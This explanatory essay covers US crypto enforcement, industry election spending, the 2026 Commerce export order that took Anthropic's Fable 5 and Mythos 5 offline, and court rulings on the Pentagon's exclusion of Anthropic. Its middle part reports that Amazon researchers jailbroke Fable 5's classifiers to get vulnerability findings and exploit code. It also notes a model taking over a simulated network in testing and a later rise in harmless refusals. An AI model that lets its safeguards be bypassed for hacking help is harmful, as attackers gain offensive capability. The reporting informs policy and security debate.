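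These judges required less than the Indian court, which weighed the harm of the 2018 bank order against its benefits. A US agency can lose under this standard, write a fuller explanation and reach the same decision again. The main effect is delay, which matters a lot to a company waiting for an answer. Coinbase got a ruling 30 months after filing its petition, but the ruling did not give it the rules it had asked for.

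### An emergency order built on false statements

The SEC suffered its worst defeat in its case against DEBT Box, for reasons unrelated to Howey. In July 2023 its lawyers accused the company of a $50 million fraud and asked Robert Shelby, a federal judge in Utah, to freeze its assets. They did this without telling the company, which the law allows when a defendant might hide the money. They told Shelby that DEBT Box was closing bank accounts and moving funds abroad at that moment. He granted the freeze and put a receiver in charge of the business.

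DEBT Box then showed that the account closures were not recent, that banks had closed accounts on their own initiative, and that a $720,000 transfer supposedly sent overseas had stayed in the United States. Shelby lifted the freeze. In March 2024 he sanctioned the SEC for what he called a gross abuse of power, finding that its lawyers had made misleading statements and then defended them after learning of the problem. He ordered the agency to pay about $1.8 million in legal costs and dismissed the case, but left the SEC free to refile it.

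A judge who hears from only one side depends entirely on that side's facts, and nobody at the SEC had checked its facts properly. Shelby did not criticise the agency for moving fast. Freezing assets before a fraudster can hide them is a sensible power, and the Telegram case shows how much an early order can achieve.

### Tornado Cash and a sanctions law from 1977

The Treasury also had trouble applying older law to crypto. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum network that pools many people's tokens so that outsiders cannot tell who withdrew whose money. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the program for any purpose.

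The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Six Tornado Cash users sued, and Coinbase paid for their case. They argued that nobody owned the programs at the core of Tornado Cash, because its developers had made them impossible to change.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed. Property, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody could own these programs or keep others from using them, and anyone with an internet connection could still run them after the sanctions. Judge Don Willett accepted that the Treasury's concern was legitimate but wrote that Congress would have to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

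The sanctions had lasted 31 months by then. They discouraged law-abiding users but could not stop the program, and the people it was most important to stop were the least likely to obey. Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the more serious charges.

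### Were the lawsuits a reasonable policy?

Gensler argued that the law was already clear and most of the industry was ignoring it. His argument has considerable merit. Congress deliberately left the definition of a security broad, because people who sell bad investments keep inventing new names for them. The SEC won against Kik, Telegram and Terraform, and even Torres agreed with it about Ripple's direct sales. Customers lost billions of dollars to frauds that honest accounting would have exposed.

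Writing rules would also have taken years, because an agency has to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer the important ones and then defend the final version in court. The SEC's new leaders set up a crypto task force on 21 January 2025, and although they wanted to write rules and had the industry's help, they took almost 19 months to publish their first proposal for token sales. A hostile industry would presumably have slowed an earlier attempt further.

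The companies replied that nobody had told them which tokens were securities. In 2018 a senior SEC official, William Hinman, said in a speech that sales of ether were not securities transactions, but other officials did not consistently repeat this. In 2019 SEC staff published a framework that listed dozens of factors without saying how much each one counted. In 2021 the SEC cleared the paperwork for Coinbase to sell its own shares to the public, then sued Coinbase two years later over the business described in that paperwork. The SEC answered that it checks whether a company has disclosed its business and does not approve the business. This is legally correct, but a company could reasonably have found it confusing.

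Registering was also harder than Gensler made it sound. A registered securities exchange may admit only brokers as members and list only securities. Crypto exchanges deal directly with the public, and most wanted to trade bitcoin, which the SEC agreed was not a security. A company that followed the advice to "come in and register" would have had to change its business completely or win a special exemption.

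Exchanges therefore have a much stronger complaint about lack of notice than companies that sold their own tokens. Kik and Telegram raised money by promising future work, which is close to what the Howey company did. Coinbase had to guess the status of more than 200 tokens created by others, under the Howey test, which two judges in the same courthouse read differently.

The other main complaint was about timing. The SEC brought no case against FTX before the exchange failed in November 2022. It charged the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a month later, and then brought 50% more cases in 2023 than in 2022. Critics thought the SEC had missed the real fraud and was making up for it by suing a company that published audited accounts. The criticism is partly unfair, since FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas and did not officially accept American customers. But Japan required exchanges to keep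 customers' money and coins separate from their own, which protected customers in a way that a later lawsuit could not. Customers of FTX's Japanese branch began withdrawing their assets in February 2023, years before most others were repaid.

### The reversal of 2025

Gensler left on 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office. Trump had promised the industry during the campaign he would dismiss Gensler. The acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, created the crypto task force the next day, and two days after that the SEC withdrew accounting guidance that banks had strongly opposed.

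SEC staff issued that guidance, Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, in March 2022 without asking for public comment. Any listed company that looked after customers' crypto-assets had to record them on its own balance sheet, as a debt to the customers and a matching asset. Banks do not normally do this with shares they hold for clients. They must hold capital in proportion to their assets, so if a bank needed capital equal to 5% of its balance sheet, storing $10 billion of customers' bitcoin would tie up $500 million. Large banks mostly stayed out of the business, an effect rather like that of the Indian order to banks. Both houses of Congress voted in May 2024 to overturn the bulletin, but President Biden vetoed the attempt. A new acting SEC chairman could end it within a day.

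The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on 27 February, its cases against the exchange Kraken and the software company Consensys in March, and its case against Binance in May. It also closed investigations of several other firms. In the Coinbase case, it told the court that it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and that its decision did not reflect a view on whether the claims were right, and it agreed not to bring the same claims again. Cornerstone counted 33 crypto cases in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and a few of those 13 date from Gensler's last weeks.

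Companies that had spent years and tens of millions of dollars defending themselves got no ruling they could rely on, and companies that had settled earlier did not get their money back. Others had left the American market or discontinued products. The reversal was also awkward because the president's family had gone into the crypto business and stood to gain from lighter rules.

### What Congress and the SEC have put in its place

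The GENIUS Act, which the Senate passed by 68 votes to 30 and Trump signed in July 2025, is the first major federal law written for crypto-assets. It covers only stablecoins used for payment. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every token, publish its reserves each month, and get a licence from a federal or state regulator. It may not pay interest to holders. A stablecoin that meets these conditions is not a security, so the Howey test no longer applies to it. TerraUSD could not have qualified because it relied on software instead of safe reserves.

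For everything else, the SEC began with an interpretation, published with guidance from the CFTC in March 2026. It sorted tokens into five groups: digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and digital securities. The two agencies also explained how a token that is not a security can still be sold as part of an investment contract, when its issuer promises work that will make it more valuable. The token can separate from those promises once the issuer has kept them or clearly failed to. This is close to Coinbase's orange-grove argument.

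The first actual rules are still only proposed. According to *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), the SEC published the 402-page Regulation Crypto Assets on 18 August 2026, and the commissioners approved it without a public meeting, having called one the week before and cancelled it. As WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes it, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering, and a larger issuer up to $75 million in any 12 months. The proposal would also override some state securities laws. Kik's 2017 sale would have been too large for either exemption, and Telegram's was more than 20 times the larger limit.

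The proposal covers only how issuers sell tokens, so it doesn't answer the question in the Coinbase case, which was what an exchange has to do. Comments closed on 20 October 2026. CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reported that in early December the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said staff should also start work on formal rules for tokenised versions of ordinary securities.

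The CLARITY Act was supposed to settle the position of exchanges by dividing the crypto market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. On 15 September 2026 it failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to move forward. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Democrats thought its ethics provisions were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*.

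The bill lapses on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. According to an industry study described in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026), passage before then was possible but unlikely. One crypto executive expects no progress until 2028, according to *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (EconoTimes, 2026).

American crypto policy is therefore easier to reverse than it looks. A future SEC could withdraw the March interpretation about as quickly as Uyeda withdrew the accounting bulletin. To undo a final rule, it would have to repeat the whole rulemaking process and give reasons that would hold up in court. Only the GENIUS Act needs a vote of Congress to change. Exchanges, the part of the industry the public uses most, have the least secure position because they rely mainly on the SEC's decision to stop suing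 them.

### Election money, first from crypto and then from AI

The industry also spent money on elections to change policy. Fairshake, a super PAC financed mostly by Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and, with two affiliated funds, spent over $130 million. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. One affiliate supported Democrats and the other Republicans, and the three groups' advertisements seldom mentioned crypto.

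Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had blocked the industry's bills, and he lost. Nearly all the candidates Fairshake supported won, but many were favourites in safe seats, so this is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. The Ohio race probably mattered more for its effect on other senators, who could see that they might lose their own seats if they opposed the industry.

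It is hard to say how much the spending changed policy. Trump had courted crypto voters and donors himself, and a Republican SEC would probably have dropped some of the lawsuits anyway. The stablecoin law passed with Democratic votes, which the spending may have helped win. But every Senate Democrat voted against the CLARITY Act in September 2026, even though Fairshake had another $193 million at the start of that year.

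AI companies and investors have copied the method closely. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, counts among its main funders Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, which was also a main funder of Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, had advised Fairshake, and both groups have separate affiliates for each party. Leading the Future wants a single light national rule on AI instead of many state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a bill on the safety of frontier models. Meta separately committed about $65 million to state elections. These sums date from before the main campaign, so the final totals for 2026 will probably be higher.

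The AI industry is more divided than crypto was. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic presented the gift as support for sensible regulation. The company's opponents, including David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, had already accused it of using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

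## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called the order the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model. Commerce applied export-control law, which Congress wrote for sensitive goods, software and know-how, to AI models, much as the SEC and the Treasury had applied old laws to crypto.

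### From voluntary testing to a ban in ten days

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. A developer could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump stated in the order that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. According to R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, he had planned a 90-day review but scrapped it after industry leaders objected.

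Officials had until 1 August to build the scheme, but Anthropic launched its models on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted partners search for security holes in their own software. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first model of its class for general use. It ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

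The government and the company already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military use of its models. Some weeks before the launch, officials approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic later added about 50 more, among them a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had first threatened export controls over a foreign user of Mythos. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order.

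Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak within days of the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling the danger Mythos posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading company's models, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

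Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official said that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A company source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

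### What the jailbreak exposed

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking ability of Mythos. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The NSA has not published an assessment.

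Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

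Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. She judged that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams routinely write demonstrations of a flaw to understand and fix it. Her judgment matters more than Anthropic's because she wasn't selling a model.

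But the two sides made different comparisons. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. An administration official cited by Fortune (2026) compared the models themselves and said no rival on the market had reached Mythos's level. The government's comparison would be the right one if a gap in the safeguards had given access to all of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's tests make it unlikely that Amazon had demonstrated such access, but they cannot show how much further a determined attacker could have taken the method. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

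### The legal theory

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which a Commerce bureau applies to goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. His letter combined four parts of this law.

1. An "is informed" letter lets Commerce require a licence from one company at once, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains.
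2. One section of the regulations, § 744.22, restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that such services might use the models, according to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw.
3. The 2018 act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
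4. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Lutnick could therefore require a licence for a Canadian engineer in California as well as for a customer in Shanghai. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the requirement, which applied until further notice to "any destination worldwide" and to foreign persons "wherever located".

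The second part fits the order badly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that § 744.22 concerns the spies of a few countries, while Lutnick restricted nearly everyone who is not American. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. A defender could answer that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, because anyone can pass on what they get from an online service. But that argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service that might interest a foreign spy, and Americans can pass things on too.

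The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter dated 18 June in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a process that the act requires. They understood that Commerce must consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies a technology as emerging. They also asked who had tested the models, whether rivals had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

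Lutnick probably did not breach the executive order, because he was using a power from the 2018 act and Trump had left the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order limited him less clearly than critics suggested. R Street wrote that it bars any mandatory licence, but Trump wrote only that one part of it did not authorise one. Even so, Lutnick imposed the kind of control that Trump had just declined to create.

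### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The deemed-export rule applies only when somebody releases technology or source code, so the order depended on what a Fable user receives. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separately considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are the clearest case, because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers who could fix the jailbreak.

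Some answers might also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as tools for cyber attack, so if Fable 5 gave a foreign customer that kind of information, the reply itself could be controlled technology. This would be a good reason to block certain replies, but a poor reason to require a licence before a foreigner can make ordinary requests, such as for help with a cover letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help to build.

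The order depended on restricting access to the running model, which is the hardest thing to fit into the law. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it. One chamber's vote is weak evidence, however, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has.

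Commerce's best argument is that distillation may transfer much of a model's ability without the weights ever moving. A rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can slowly work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The essay argues that a chatbot's reply should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillation may work far better than reverse engineering.

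Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, since export law covers intangible technology and allows immediate letters, but he was far from certain that it covered all foreign use of a model. He thought the Pentagon's blacklisting, by contrast, was legally dubious. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because the powers were not designed for AI systems open to the public. He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Despite their different wording, both doubted that Commerce could stop every foreigner from using a model just because some of its answers might be dangerous.

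Other laws would not obviously have worked better. The Biden administration had put model weights on the list of controlled items, which might have given Commerce a firmer basis, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury restricts some cloud services under the 1977 sanctions law, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a model's answers may qualify. The Treasury had also lost the Tornado Cash case in November 2024 because it read the same law too broadly.

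### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic cut off Americans, whom Lutnick had not forbidden to use either model, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. As R Street explains, people open an account with an email address and a few details, without showing a passport. An internet address gives a rough location, which a virtual private network can disguise. Even a correct location would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule covers a French citizen in Chicago. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and with possibly hundreds of millions of users, some mistakes were certain.

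Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic chose to remove the models completely. Anthropic may have had a real choice with Mythos 5, because its users were a limited set of organisations that the company knew by name and could have asked to admit only American staff. But large technology firms and banks employ many foreigners, and Anthropic would have had to trust every partner's records from the first evening. It had no comparable option for Fable 5.

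The letter also covered Mythos 5, for no obvious technical reason. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, to let its vetted users do security work, so officials learned nothing new about it from the discovery that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. Including it makes more sense if they were also worried about which foreign organisations had access. Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed source, that the order was issued partly because of suspicion that a China-linked group had access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

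### Acting first and settling the facts later

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the simplest defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, the cautious course was to stop the export at once and argue about the technical merits afterwards. A company can switch a model back on, but nobody can take back a skill that an attacker has already used.

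The officials also had reasons to be afraid on 12 June. Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and AISI had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. Now a large company with no obvious motive to hurt its own investment was reporting a flaw in the safeguards, and the NSA had apparently taken the report seriously. A pause of a few days to assess the extent of the flaw is defensible under the test of overreaction set out earlier, which goes by what officials could estimate on the day.

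Anthropic objected that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. This complaint is a little weaker than it sounds, because Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. Anthropic's objection to the standard for a recall is stronger. Every leading model has some jailbreak, so if a narrow one justifies a recall, the government could recall any of them at any time. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic and asked for the restrictions to end.

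What the ban achieved depends mostly on what other models could do. If Kimi K2.7 could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, an attacker could download it instead, and leakage for that harm was close to 100%. In that case, the ban could have prevented only the further harm that officials feared but had not demonstrated. The government needed some evidence of that further harm to justify an 18-day ban on everyone, and it has published none.

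Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that it should have the power to block a frontier model that outside assessment found to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The company's deeper complaint was that Commerce had acted without publishing criteria or giving it a real chance to respond. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes a similar criticism without taking Anthropic's side on the facts. It argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, that case relied on one company's unvalidated report about another company's product.

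### How the order ended

Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence but gave no expiry date, and officials disagreed about what would end the ban. One official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the ban once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think is impossible for any current model. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

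Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, and the letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A Commerce spokesman presented the two weeks this took as evidence of how fast the department had worked. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

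Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited Reuters. In public he said the two weeks had gone into ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic listed its commitments in more detail:

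- It would give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Several of these commitments extended work that Anthropic was already doing with Commerce's testing centre. The company also trained a new classifier that, by its own measure, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said the testing centre's researchers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that about the old safeguards, the ban is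 harder to justify, but this is Anthropic's account of their view.

According to Fortune, an official told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Trump had made testing voluntary on 2 June, but after 12 June a developer that declined it knew that Commerce might act against it. The government had gained most of the power a licensing law would give it, without a debate in Congress or the published criteria and right of appeal that such a law would normally include.

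### The customers and the only lawsuit

Nobody seems to have measured customers' losses from the shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check whether their internal tools, sales platforms or code systems relied on the two models, since these could stop working even in companies with only American staff. Most customers probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few had had time to build much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The order, which was meant to protect the United States, also interrupted a close ally's safety work by cutting off AISI while it was testing the models.

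On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued in the federal court in Washington. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its programmers include Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case, presumably because it was negotiating with the same officials and preparing to sell shares to the public.

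Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and the 1977 sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed that Fable 5's answers were informational materials that the government could not restrict. Grayscale beat the SEC by showing that the agency had treated similar products differently without a good reason. The same complaint would have been natural against an order that covered one AI company and not its rivals, but a court might never have considered it, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion had a better chance with the argument that access to a model is not an export.

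Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Customers have little reason to keep paying lawyers once a product works again, and judges often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

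## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic arose from a contract dispute, not a capability jump. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human in control. Two courts reviewed sudden national-security measures against the company and reached opposite results within a month. No court ruled on the June export order, so these two decisions are the closest guide to how American judges treat such measures.

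### The measures and the two laws behind them

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for military work had always ruled out both uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

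On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The government then took three steps in five days:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary.
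2. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
3. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal decisions excluding Anthropic under two different laws. The Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

Section 3252 dates from 2011 and protects the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal purchasing and covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things, or may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function.

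Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the two posts and the section 3252 decision. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", Fortune reported. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. Contractors therefore could not use Claude on defence contracts while the case went on.

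### The San Francisco ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on five grounds in her final decision on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

**Retaliation for speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, and the government could then defend itself by showing that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin relied on the government's statements to find that motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and a Pentagon memo said the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press.

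The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to sign would have been enough by itself. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract said, and Lin concluded that, on this argument, signing would not have prevented the exclusion.

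The Pentagon did not give Anthropic a hearing before excluding it. Except in an emergency, the government must let a company respond before taking away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. Lin thought a hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in the Pentagon's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not contest, Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version and decide when to install it, so Lin saw no emergency.

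Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, and found that Anthropic fell outside the definition because it had stated its position openly. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no evidence for that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

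Lin found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to decide in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives, either in the record or in six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth instead used one by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Lin ruled that these errors were not harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

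The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Lin found the formal decision arbitrary and capricious, the same ground on which the SEC lost its case against Grayscale. The government's reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of future updates.

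The government's other actions made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security three days before calling it a risk. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials were discussing how to use Mythos. Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext.

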